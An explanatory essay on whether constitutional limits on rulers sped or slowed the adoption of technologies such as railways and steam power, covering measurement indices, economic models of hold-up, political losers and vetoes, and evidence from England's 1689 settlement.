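# Did limits on rulers speed or slow the adoption of transformative technologies?

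## What is a constrained ruler, and what counts as adopting a technology?

Economic historians disagree about whether political limits on rulers help a country adopt major new technologies. Institutionalists argue that political rules, above all limits on rulers, explain much of long-run economic growth. In their view, people with money will dig canals if a parliament or a court can stop the king from seizing them. Critics reply that the evidence is thin, that some rulers without such limits adopted new machines quickly, and that a parliament with the power to restrain a king can also block a railway. The disputed cases range from the printing press to nuclear power. The same question now arises for AI, because laws, regulators and courts can delay the release of an AI system.

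Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by a limit on a ruler and what they count as adopting a technology.

### Limits, elections, law and capacity

A constraint on the executive is a rule or body, such as a parliament or court, that can stop a ruler or government from acting alone. Political scientists often measure constraints by counting veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement the government needs to change policy. *Forging then Taming Leviathan* (Hanson 2014) defines constraints on rulers this way. Under this definition, a veto player need not be elected and may represent only a few hundred landowners.

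Poland-Lithuania placed strict limits on its kings, even though most of the population had no vote and the state could barely pay for an army. Few European monarchs had less freedom of action. The kings needed the consent of a parliament of nobles for new laws and taxes, and from the middle of the seventeenth century a single deputy could break up a session by objecting.

Democracy concerns who chooses the ruler. Alvarez Barreno (2025), in *Executive Constraints and Economic Growth*, calls parliaments and courts "horizontal" constraints and competitive elections "vertical" ones. A country can hold competitive elections but have only weak checks on its ruler between them. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users’ Manual*, the coding guide for a dataset on political regimes, gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who governed within only slight to moderate limits in the early years of the French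 Fifth Republic.

The rule of law means that laws are public and predictable, and that courts enforce property and contracts. Prussia had a good deal of this under absolute monarchy. Its law code of 1794 spelled out property rights in thousands of articles, half a century before the country had a national parliament. But these protections depended on the king's restraint. In 1779 Frederick II jailed judges because he disliked their verdict in a miller's lawsuit, and no institution in Prussia could overrule him.

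State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer and carry out its decisions. Stalin's Soviet Union had a lot of it. In 1941, the government moved whole factories east of the Urals within months. But the country had no competitive elections or independent courts, and nobody could veto Stalin's decisions.

The differences matter because a new technology may need one of these things and not the others. A railway needs a state with the capacity to survey land and force its sale. It also needs investors who expect to keep their profits, and a limit on the ruler might reassure them. Hanson argues that poor countries gain more from a capable state and rich ones more from checks on rulers, so an average over all countries can mislead. It is also hard to separate the effects of checks and elections in recent history. In data from 1950 to 2018, Alvarez Barreno found few cases with a strong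 check on the ruler and no competitive elections. The nineteenth century, with its many parliaments of landowners, has more.

### How researchers score a ruler

Polity is the oldest of the three datasets that matter most here. According to the Polity Project, its current edition covers 167 countries from 1800 to 2018. Coders read histories of each country and place its chief executive on a seven-point scale for every year:

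- At 1 the ruler has unlimited authority. He may ignore the constitution, dismiss the assembly at will or govern by decree.
- At 3 he meets some real but limited resistance, such as a legislature that blocks some of his decrees.
- At 5 a legislature or council often changes or defeats his proposals, and sometimes refuses him money.
- At 7 other bodies match or outweigh him in most fields. Most parliamentary systems belong here, since the prime minister needs parliament's support to stay in office.

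The even numbers mark cases in between. The Polity IV Project's list of bodies that can check a ruler includes councils of nobles, the army in countries prone to coups, and the ruling party of a one-party state. An oligarchy can therefore score as high as a democracy, as a measure of limits on rulers should allow.

Many researchers, however, use the combined Polity score, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy and measures more than limits on the ruler. A ruler with unlimited authority adds three points to a country's autocracy total, and a ruler whom other bodies match or outweigh in power adds four points to its democracy total. Limits on the ruler thus account for seven of the twenty points between the extremes. The rest reflects how the country picks its leaders and how freely people compete for influence. If early railways correlate with a high Polity score,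 that does not show whether they correlate with limits on the ruler. Scores in the middle of the scale are even harder to interpret, because the version adapted for studies over time scores years in which central government collapsed altogether as 0, the same as a stable regime of mixed character.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, usually asks five or more country experts each question, then combines their answers in a statistical model that allows for disagreement and gives a range of uncertainty around each score. Its main advantage is that it measures different aspects of constraint separately. One index covers judicial constraints and is built from five indicators: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether it complies with the high court, whether it complies with other courts, how independent the high court is, and how independent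 the lower courts are. Another index covers legislative constraints. A third combines property rights and predictable enforcement of the law with personal freedoms.

The project's historical data, described in *Introducing the Historical Varieties of Democracy Dataset*, include about 260 indicators for 91 states and large colonies, many of them covered from 1789 to 1920. V-Dem advises caution with the legislative constraints index because its statistical model does not reliably produce stable estimates. It also warns that some factual series may jump around 1900, where the historical and modern coding meet, even if nothing changed in the country. The liberal component index, which Our World in Data's *Liberal component index* (2026) presents for 1789 to 2025, combines limits on the executive with individual rights and equality before the law, so it does not measure limits on rulers alone.

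### Counting vetoes

The key measure for the history of telephones and electricity is the political constraint index, created by Witold Henisz, a management scholar at the Wharton School. It measures how hard it is for any one actor to change a country's policy. Henisz counts the bodies that can veto a change, then checks whether the same party controls them.

*POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz, 2015) derives the score from a simple model in which policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1. Each veto player has a favourite point and accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to that point. The score is one minus the share of the line on which all the veto players would agree to a change. A ruler who faces no other veto player scores 0.

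If there is also one independent chamber of parliament, the ruler's favourite policy, the chamber's favourite and the existing policy sit at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on the line, in any of six orders. In two of these, the existing policy is in the middle, so the ruler and the chamber want to move it in opposite directions, nothing can change and the score is 1. In the other four, both want to move it the same way, and the changes that suit both cover half the line, so the score is 1/2. The average is (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 6, or 2/3.

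Adding a second independent chamber brings the number of points to four, spaced a fifth of the line apart. Half the time, the existing policy is at one end of the four, so all three players want to move it in the same direction. They agree on changes covering 2/5 of the line, and the score is 3/5. The other half of the time, at least one player objects to any change, and the score is 1. The average is 4/5. Each further veto player raises the score by less than the one before.

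Party control then lowers the score. If the ruler's party holds every seat in the only chamber, the chamber does not constrain the ruler and the score returns to 0. Between the extremes, Henisz uses the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties.

| Who can veto | Who holds the legislature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler alone | no legislature | 0 |
| Ruler and one chamber | fully independent of the ruler | 2/3 |
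| Ruler and two chambers | both fully independent of the ruler | 4/5 |
| Ruler and one chamber | ruler's party holds every seat | 0 |
| Ruler and one chamber | ruler's party, large majority (probability 1/4) | 1/6 |
| Ruler and one chamber | ruler's side, fragmented coalition (probability 3/4) | 1/2 |

Henisz (2002), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, gives the example of Guyana. In 1990 the president's party held 42 of 53 seats and the country scored 0.237. After a change of government, the new ruling party had a smaller majority and the score rose to 0.365, though the constitution still provided for one president and one legislative chamber.

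The zero for a lone ruler is partly a choice. The same averaging would give one player a score of 1/3, because on average such a ruler would see only two-thirds of the line as an improvement on existing policy. Henisz assigns 0 instead because, he argues, an unchecked ruler always gets the policy he wants. That is reasonable, but it doubles the gap between a country with no parliament and one with a single independent chamber, and many nineteenth-century comparisons depend on that gap. Other scales space the steps differently. *Measures of Political Risk (2016)* describes a World Bank index that rises by equal amounts with each additional veto player.

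Polity and Henisz's constraint index can also rate the same government differently. A prime minister who leads a disciplined majority depends on parliament to stay in office, which puts the country at or near the top of Polity's scale. In Henisz's index, the same majority lowers the score towards 0. Both scores are valid, because parliament can remove the prime minister, who can meanwhile pass almost any law the party will support.

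The constraint index is also weaker for older periods. The version that reaches back to 1800 counts only the executive and the chambers of the legislature. A separate version adds courts and provincial governments, but for nearly every country it starts no earlier than 1960. Neither version includes armies, churches or informal powers, so a king who dared not cross his clergy looks as free as one who could ignore them. Henisz also took part of the information on which legislatures had real power from Polity, so agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

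### From invention to wide use

Adoption is the use of a technology in a place, as distinct from its invention. A country can be quick to adopt technologies it didn't invent, and most countries can get new technology only this way. First use also differs from wide use. A single telephone line between a palace and a ministry counts as first use but changes very little.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured separately when a technology arrived and how intensively it was used, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They plotted the use of each technology over time and found that the curves for different countries have much the same shape. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means it was used less after it arrived. The average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years. Over two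 centuries poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival dates, but the gap in intensity of use widened. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as Western ones. A study of first dates and a study of machines per head can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same country without either being wrong.

Here, a technology is transformative when it changes the way many other trades work and obliges people to reorganise around it. Economists use the narrower term "general purpose technology" for one that serves almost every industry. Steam power and electricity qualify on any definition. Nuclear power fits less well because it makes a familiar product by a new method, but it required such large and risky investments that politics strongly affected it.

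The standard source of figures is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, or CHAT, by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. It extends their earlier, smaller collection, NBER's *Historical Cross-Country Technology Adoption (HCCTA) Dataset*. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes records on about 104 technologies in 161 countries, beginning in the early nineteenth century for older technologies such as steamships and ending in 2003. Some entries measure equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships. Others measure output, such as tons of steel from a given type of furnace, or users, such as households with cable television. Coverage is weighted toward health care, which accounts for 44 of the technologies.

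Researchers usually compare countries of different sizes by dividing by population, which gives telephones or kilowatt-hours per head. This shows how much of a technology a country has but not how many people share it, since a few heavy users can produce the same figure as many light ones. Comin and Hobijn also describe a measure in years, which is how long ago the United States last had the level of use that another country has now. With either measure, falling use of a technology need not mean failure; the tonnage of sailing ships, for example, fell because shipowners had moved to steam.

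Dates of first use are the easiest measure of adoption to misread, though they look the simplest. Henisz treats a country as an adopter from the first year with a figure above zero in the historical statistics. The 1999 draft of that study dates the first electricity in the United States to 1902, though it also dates Thomas Edison's central generation of power to 1882. It dates Russia's first telephones to 1964, though St Petersburg had a telephone exchange in the 1880s. Such dates record when somebody began to publish a series, and governments that published statistics early often answered to a parliament.

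### Why a correlation does not settle the cause

The effect of limits on rulers is hard to isolate because rich, literate, trading countries have tended to have both constrained rulers and new technology. Wealth pays for railways and also creates merchants with the means to demand a say over taxes. Literacy creates buyers for printed books and readers of political pamphlets. Foreign trade brings in both machines and ideas about government. Constrained rulers and new technology would therefore appear together even if limits on rulers had no effect on technology.

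Adopting technology can also lead to limits on rulers. A country that industrialises early acquires factory owners and an urban middle class, and these groups may then force limits on the ruler. Adoption also affects income. Comin and Mestieri estimate that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and they attribute about three-quarters of the growth in that ratio to differences in how technology spread. Income is therefore partly a result of adoption as well as a cause of it, so it is hard to hold constant.

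The usual remedy is to compare countries with similar income, literacy and trade, but nineteenth-century figures are often missing. Henisz had 6,901 country-year observations from before a country's first recorded telephone and 5,754 from before its first recorded electricity. Fewer than 300 included economic data. He therefore could not separate the effect of politics on first use from the effect of income, and he conceded that unobserved features of the countries might explain the result.

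Researchers have two main ways around this. They can follow a single country over time, so that its geography and much of its culture stay fixed while its politics changes. Or they can study a moment when the limits on a ruler changed abruptly for reasons unconnected with technology, as many historians believe happened in England in 1689. Both methods help, but other things usually change at the same time as a country's constitution, which makes their effects hard to separate.

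## Why would limits on a ruler speed adoption, and why would they slow it?

Limits on a ruler can reassure the people who pay for a new technology, but they can also give its opponents a way to block it. Economists have built simple models of both effects. The models differ mainly in whether they focus on investors, rulers, people who live off the older technology, or officials who must approve a project.

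### Money sunk in the ground

A canal is expensive to dig and can't be moved. Before digging starts, the ruler needs investors and will promise them generous terms. Once the canal is built, the investors depend on him, because he can seize it, tax away the tolls or cancel the charter. Investors who foresee this won't fund the canal. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it also hurts the ruler, who loses the taxes the canal would have brought in.

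Suppose a canal costs 100 and earns 12 a year forever. An investor who discounts future income at 5% a year values it at 12/0.05, or 240. If there is also a probability h, at the end of each year, that the ruler seizes the canal without compensation, each year's tolls are worth (1 − h)/1.05 times the previous year's, and the canal is worth 12/(0.05 + h). The risk of seizure lowers the canal's value by as much as adding h to the discount rate would.

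| Yearly risk of seizure | Value of the canal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 |
| 2% | 171 |
| 5% | 120 |
| 7% | 100 |
| 10% | 80 |

If the yearly risk of losing the canal is above 7%, the canal is worth less than it costs and nobody digs it. At 7%, the owners have slightly less than an even chance of still holding it after ten years, and less than a 3% chance after fifty.

If a new parliament cuts the yearly risk from 6% to 1%, canals that earn between 6 and 11 a year become worth building. The canal that earns 12 would be built either way, so the lower risk only makes its owners richer.

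*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make a promise not to seize wealth believable. He can build a reputation for keeping his word, or he can accept rules that stop him from breaking it. Reputation works while he cares about the future. Suppose a king can seize 100 today or collect 8 a year in taxes. If he discounts at 5%, the taxes are worth 160, so he chooses them. In a war in which he may lose his throne, he might discount at 20%, which makes the taxes worth only 40, so he seizes the 100. A ruler may also break his word when he no longer needs the people he gave it to. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating there on a larger scale.

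A parliament helps in these emergencies because the king needs its agreement however desperate he is. That makes his promise a credible commitment, meaning that others believe it because he can't easily break it. North and Weingast use this argument to explain why lenders trusted the English government after 1689, though the political scientist David Stasavage has since argued that it mattered which party controlled Parliament.

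The argument assumes that whoever can veto a seizure will oppose it. Wealthy investors with seats in parliament will protect investors, but a chamber of landowners might protect estates and let the king seize a canal company's assets. Parliament could also seize property itself, and North and Weingast think the English settlement worked partly because the Crown and Parliament each restrained the other.

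This argument also assumes that private people supply the money and can't get it back. A merchant who buys cloth for 100 and sells it for 112 a year later would give up at a similar risk, a little over 6%, of the ruler taking the whole stock. But the merchant decides again each year and can leave when he hears that the king is short of money, whereas the canal's owners decided only once. So if commitment is what matters, limits on rulers should make a large difference to privately built canals, railways and power stations, and much less to a printing press that its owner can load onto a cart. They should also matter little where the state pays for the railway.

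### Rulers who fear replacement

A ruler can respect private property and still reject a profitable technology, even though a richer country would give him more to tax. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have tried to explain why. Their example is railways in 1850, when Britain had 9,797 km of track and the Russian empire had 501 km.

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) models a monopolist who also controls the government. For example, a ruling family might own the only cloth factory, earning 20 from it and collecting 50 in taxes from the public. If a rival arrives with a better machine, blocking him costs the family 5. Letting him in wipes out the factory's profits, but the family can then collect 30 in taxes from him, more than the 20 it earned from the factory.

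If the family is certain to stay in power, it lets the rival in and collects 80, compared with 65 if it blocks him. But suppose the rival's new wealth, or unrest in his factory town, would cut the family's chance of keeping power from 90% to 60%. Letting him in is then worth 60% of 80, or 48. Blocking him is worth 90% of the 50 in taxes, plus the 20 in profits the family keeps even out of office, minus the cost of 5. That comes to 60, so the family blocks him.

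The family blocks when (q − s)T + Π − sT\* is greater than C, where q is its chance of keeping power if it blocks and s is its chance if it doesn't. T is its revenue from the public, Π is its factory profit, T\* is the tax it could take from the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

Acemoglu and Robinson call such a family a political loser, because the technology weakens its hold on power whatever it does to its income. The rival would pay the family to step aside, but nobody could make him keep paying once the family had lost power. The ruler can't trust his successors after he has let investors build, just as the investors can't trust him after they have built.

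A limit on the ruler can change the cost of blocking in this calculation. If the family needs parliament's consent for a ban, and getting that consent raises the cost from 5 to 20, blocking is worth only 45 and the rival gets in.

The later version of the theory adds political competition. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006), citizens see whether their ruler has allowed a new technology, learn how hard it would be to remove him, and then decide whether to do so. Allowing the technology makes him more popular because the country gets richer, but it also disrupts what kept him in office. For example, merchants get rich enough to challenge him, or unrest breaks out in provinces where he has posted no soldiers.

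Three numbers decide the outcome:

- α is how much the technology multiplies output. A gain of 10% means α = 1.1.
- μ is the advantage the ruler has over any challenger if he allows the technology.
- γ is how many times larger that advantage would be if he blocked it. If γ is 1, the technology does him no political harm.

A ruler who allows the technology survives with probability 1/2 + μ. One who blocks it survives with probability 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1), where the last part is the public's resentment at the income it has missed. (Neither probability can go below 0 or above 1.) If he survives in the richer country his income is α times as large, so he allows the technology when α times the first probability is at least as large as the second. With α = 1.1 and γ = 3, the choices look like this:

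| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survives if he allows it | Survives if he blocks it | Choice | Choice with a foreign enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | allows | allows |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | blocks | blocks |
| 0.35 | 85% | 100% | blocks | allows |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | allows | allows |

Rulers block new technology when they have challengers but are safe as long as nothing changes. A ruler with no advantage over his challengers adopts it, because he could lose power if he left the public poorer than it could be. A ruler whom nobody can remove also adopts it, because it brings him more revenue and doesn't threaten his position.

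The last column adds an enemy whom the ruler has an 80% chance of surviving without the technology and an 88% chance with it, because richer countries defend themselves better. This is enough to make the ruler at 0.35, who was already close to allowing the technology, allow it, but not the ruler at 0.2. With these formulas, a threat of invasion cannot strengthen the case for a technology by more than the technology raises output, which is 10% here. Outside pressure should therefore help most with technologies that raise output a lot.

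Office can also bring a ruler income unrelated to the new technology, such as rents from estates worked by serfs. The more of this income he receives, the more he has to lose and the longer he blocks the technology. Acemoglu and Robinson see curbing such income as the clearest benefit of limits on rulers. An earlier version of their paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), gives the example of the United States, where the separation of powers restricted what politicians could extract from office.

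The theory gives less support to constrained government than it may seem to, because the model measures how secure a ruler is, not how free he is to act. Acemoglu and Robinson put nineteenth-century Britain, the usual example of a constrained government, at the secure end along with Germany, because the House of Lords protected the landed aristocracy. They put the United States at the competitive end. A little constraint could even slow adoption. If a previously unassailable king faces a parliament strong enough to threaten him but too weak to stop him from banning a technology, he moves from the bottom row of the table to the middle.

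Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical readings speculative, and μ seems hard to measure before knowing what the ruler did. For example, they attribute Russia's turn towards industry after the Crimean War to the foreign threat that defeat exposed. But they also think the defeat weakened the tsar at home, and in their model weakening a ruler may make him more or less likely to block new technology, depending on how strong he was before.

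### People who live off the old technology

Most opponents of a new machine are weavers, boatmen or factory owners who would lose their income and, because they don't rule, have to persuade a government to help them. The economist Mancur Olson centred his 1982 theory on them. As Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) summarises it, stable societies accumulate organised groups that fight over shares of existing income. These groups bargain slowly, and many gain from keeping things as they are, which slows the adoption of new technology.

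Small groups win these fights because they are easier to organise. Say a new loom would cost 1,000 weavers £30 a year each and save a million customers two shillings a year each. The customers would gain £100,000 and the weavers would lose £30,000, so a ban would leave the country £70,000 a year worse off. But the weavers will travel to the capital to argue for a ban because each has £30 a year at stake, while two shillings is too little to bring customers there to oppose it.

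*For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004) turns this idea into a formal model. Workers skilled in an old method offer the government money to ban the new one and competing imports. They can shut workers who don't pay their share out of the trade. Unskilled outsiders may organise too, but none of them contributes, because each benefits from an open industry whether or not he does. The government cares about both national income and the money it receives.

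The price of the weavers' ban therefore depends on how much the minister values his own money over national income. If he values £1 in his own pocket as much as £3 of national income, he will sell the ban for about £23,000 a year, which the weavers can afford. If he values it as much as £2, he will want £35,000, and the weavers do better to give up. Courts and auditors that make corruption riskier have much the same effect as a more honest minister. Bridgman and colleagues also found that governments give more protection against small improvements than against large ones, because a government loses less by banning a small one.

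Monopoly could do far more damage than earlier estimates suggested, which put the loss at a few per cent of output at most. Prescott and Parente (1997), in *Monopoly Rights*, modelled a country where, in every industry, a group of workers or other suppliers has the sole right to serve firms that use a particular production process. They calculated that ending the arrangement could roughly triple output with no extra labour or capital. The gain is so large because the monopoly, besides raising prices, keeps worse technology in use and leads people to use it inefficiently. The figure comes from the model, not from a country that tried the reform.

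Stephen Parente's own example is the Indian textile industry of the early twentieth century. *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are* describes how strikes stopped mills from giving each worker more looms, and how steep tariffs on foreign cloth protected the old methods. India was then a British colony, so incumbents can evidently win protection without a sovereign parliament to lobby.

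Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that economic losers block many technologies on their own. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines, failed. They argue that a group strong enough to ban a machine should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the gains. Bridgman and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that the government can only ban a technology or leave it alone. That assumption is fairly realistic for a trade that has influence over one ministry but not the treasury, but less convincing for a landed class that controls the state.

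Limits on government can either speed or slow adoption. If the weavers need a second chamber to approve their ban, and its members also want £23,000, the total is over £46,000 and the weavers can't pay. But if the law already forbids the loom unless both chambers license it, the weavers need only one chamber to refuse, and they can choose the cheaper one. Mokyr and Nye (2007), in *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth*, cite a real case of this kind, in which Cheshire's members of parliament held up improvements to the River Weaver for about two decades.

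Mokyr and Nye also point out that Olson's argument conflicts with the one about commitment. Investors want the law to protect property, but a monopoly is also property, and a very secure monopoly can do more harm than one the king might cancel. They argue that eighteenth-century Britain prospered because Parliament protected property in general but was willing to override particular owners who stood in the way.

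Olson's theory is about how long a country has been stable. Interest groups accumulate in any stable country, with or without a parliament, so young constrained governments should adopt technologies faster than old ones. He also thought that a strong national government weakened local groups, because they would have to win over the whole country instead of one town. If vested interests are the main obstacle, they should delay technologies that replace existing ones, such as railways where canals already exist, but not other technologies. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) bases its test on this difference.

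### Adding up refusals

Vetoes can slow a technology even if the bodies that hold them generally favour it and none is corrupt or afraid of losing power. Suppose five bodies must approve a railway and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The railway passes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With one body the probability would be 80%, and with ten about 11%.

This result assumes that the bodies decide independently. If one party controls all five and they always vote alike, the chance of approval is 80% again, which is why Henisz adjusts his index for party control. If the promoters apply every year and the bodies consider each application afresh, they have an 86% chance of approval within five years, so the vetoes mostly cause delay. But if one body refuses because its members own the canal, applying again achieves nothing until someone buys them out or votes them out.

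It also matters whether promoters need approval from every authority or from only one. If any of five provinces can license the railway on its own, the chance that at least one agrees is above 99.9%. So a federation and a country with many checks within its central government may have the same number of independent authorities but very different chances of adopting a new technology.

The same multiplication protects a permission that already exists. If five bodies must agree to repeal the railway's licence, and each has a 20% chance of refusing, an attempt succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 80% if only one body had to agree. Vetoes therefore make existing law harder to change, whether or not the law is good.

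The canal from the beginning shows how the two effects combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone tries to have its charter revoked. If a single body decides, the yearly risk of loss is 8%, the canal is worth 92, and nobody digs it even with permission. If five bodies must agree, the risk falls to 3.3% and the canal is worth 145. Only a third of applications succeed, but those canals get built. If the chance of an attempt is only 1% a year, canals are good investments under either system, but the country with a single body approves 80% of them and the other approves 33%. So extra vetoes help most where governments often take property, and mainly block good projects where governments seldom do.

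### Lawful until banned, or banned until approved

Whether limits speed or slow a technology therefore depends heavily on its legal status when it arrives. If anyone may use it until the government forbids it, every limit on the government helps adoption. A ruler who fears the technology needs other people's consent to ban it, the weavers have more politicians to pay, and investors can expect the law to stay as it is. If nobody may use the technology without approval, the ruler can block it by withholding his signature, and the weavers need to win over only one of the people who must approve it. Investors still benefit if a licence is hard to revoke, but they have to get one first.

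Comparing steam engines with railways is one way to tell these explanations apart. A mill owner who installs a steam engine in his own building usually needs nobody's agreement. A railway company has to cross the land of hundreds of owners, some of whom will refuse to sell, so it needs the state to force them. It also needs far more money and can't move its track, which makes it more exposed to seizure. If fear of seizure is the main obstacle to adoption, countries with constrained rulers should be ahead in steam engines and further ahead in privately built railways. If vetoes and vested interests matter more, their lead should shrink or disappear for technologies that need permission, such as railways.

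## Did the English settlement of 1689 bring the early use of new machines?

England put new limits on its kings in 1689. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful steam engine, at a coal mine near Dudley, and by the end of the century Britain had more steam engines than the rest of Europe combined. Institutionalists often treat the settlement as a cause of this lead. If they are right, the limits on the Crown must have made capital cheaper or safer, and the better supply of capital must have led people to build machines. There is good evidence that the government could borrow more easily after 1689, but much weaker evidence that this affected the use of steam engines.

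### What Parliament won

The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. North and Weingast collect these cases and add that the Stuarts dismissed judges who ruled against them.

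In late 1688 the Dutch leader William of Orange landed in England with an army, and James II fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter, and in 1689 it passed the Bill of Rights, which barred the Crown from raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast argue that the settlement made the king's promises to lenders credible because he now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the new Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown unless Parliament agreed.

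Lenders responded within a few years, as North and Weingast's figures show:

| Date | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | none raised |
| 1694–95 | £8.4 million | 14% and 8% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

In nine years government debt rose from 2 or 3% of national income to about 40%. North and Weingast reason that since the government was borrowing far more than before at a lower rate, lenders must have thought it a safer borrower. Private finance grew too, with yearly trade in one class of short-dated securities rising from £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. North and Weingast call secure contracts one necessary condition for a modern economy, but they don't claim to have shown that the settlement caused the Industrial Revolution. They admit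 that nobody has the evidence to say what would have happened under the Stuarts.

Interest rates on government loans reflected more than trust in the Crown. In March 1694 the government took one loan at 14% and another at 8%, and trust can't have changed that much within a month. The 8% loan founded the Bank of England. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, explains that its subscribers accepted less interest because they also got the valuable right to issue banknotes.

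### Did capital become cheaper?

If the settlement made property safer, land prices should have risen relative to rents. As with the canal, buyers who want a 5% return on a perfectly safe asset will want 6% if there is a 1% chance each year that the king will take it. The return on land should therefore have fallen as that risk fell.

The economic historian Gregory Clark looked for a fall of this kind in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996). He used records of assets held by English charities between 1540 and 1837, including farmland, houses, tithes and private loans, and compared returns before and after 1688 and in calm and violent years. Neither the settlement nor the civil war made much difference to returns. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark describes a much slower fall, from 10% or more in the Middle Ages to 4 to 5% by the eve of the Industrial Revolution.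 He concludes that private property in England was already secure by 1600.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, objects that a king in need of money was unlikely to take from charities first. The assets most at risk were those that depended on official permission, such as the right to trade in a foreign region or charge tolls on an improved river. Investment in roads and rivers rose sharply after 1689. Clark's evidence is therefore strong for ordinary land and houses, which made up much of the country's wealth, but weaker for projects that needed a charter.

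Government debt did not quickly become cheap either. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of war. British rates also rose and fell with Dutch ones, so the 3% loan of 1731 partly reflected low interest rates abroad. Britain's debt per head was lower than Holland's until about 1780, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. According to figures Cox quotes, in the early 1690s the English Crown paid 10% on short-term loans, while the French king, with no parliament to restrain him, offered 5% on long-term ones.

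One answer is that interest rates are the wrong thing to measure. A lender who distrusts a king gains little by charging him 20%, because the higher the interest, the more the king saves by not paying. The lender does better to offer a small, short loan, or nothing. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, therefore call the interest-rate evidence a "red herring" and look at how much the government could borrow. Cox also looks at the amount borrowed, and finds no long-term funded debt before 1693, then £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. This seems to me the right way to judge government credit, but it doesn't support the claim that private capital became cheaper.

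The loans also grew because taxes did. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. By Cox's figures, they had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Lenders might trust a government with three times the income whether or not a parliament restrained it, so some of their new confidence may reflect the state's greater capacity to tax. But Parliament would probably not have voted such taxes for a king it couldn't control.

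Murrell (2017), in *Design and evolution in institutional development*, tested for a wider change by estimating when each of fifty series of social and economic data shifted in the decades around 1688. The year 1688 did not stand out, and change was under way before the revolution and continued after it. London's capital market fits this pattern. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, finds that modest improvements before the eighteenth century had already helped to lower the cost of capital. Murrell's test can't rule out a sudden change in one market, and government borrowing clearly had one, but it makes a sudden change in the whole economy hard to believe.

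### Which limits, and in whose hands?

Cox thinks the settlement worked mainly by keeping the king short of money. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year. Cox calculates that Parliament could threaten to withdraw 7% of James's income and 69% of William's, allowing for how soon each grant ran out. Parliament used this power to gain control over new borrowing and, later, to force out ministers it disliked, which was much less dangerous than deposing a king or leaving an army unpaid.

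He also corrects the usual account of the veto. Parliament could stop the king from taking out a new loan, but no legislature can veto a default. If the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little, the king and Parliament must both agree to a new tax, and either can cause a default by refusing. Extra veto players make it harder to pass a law that pays a debt as well as one that cancels it.

So lenders had to care who sat in Parliament, because most members were landowners who could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting. Stasavage argues that lenders were safe when they belonged to a coalition strong enough to protect them, and in England that coalition was the Whig party. Whig landowners voted for land taxes to service the debt, and in return London's financiers supported them on religion and the war with France. The Tories disliked both the debt and the taxes. The constitution did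 not change when they took over the ministry and won a landslide in the Commons in 1710, but Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and November. The next year the government was struggling to pay its navy debts and forced the creditors to accept shares in the South Sea Company instead. Stasavage estimates that interest rates on loans from 1690 to 1730 were about two percentage points lower when Whigs controlled both houses than when Tories did, though he had few loans to work with.

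A French proposal of 1715 supports the same point. The duke of Saint-Simon wanted the regent to summon the Estates General, a national assembly that had last met in 1614, because he expected it to repudiate the royal debt. Most deputies would come from the provinces, where few people had lent to the king, and they would prefer a default to new taxes. An assembly with real power over the French Crown might have ruined the Crown's creditors.

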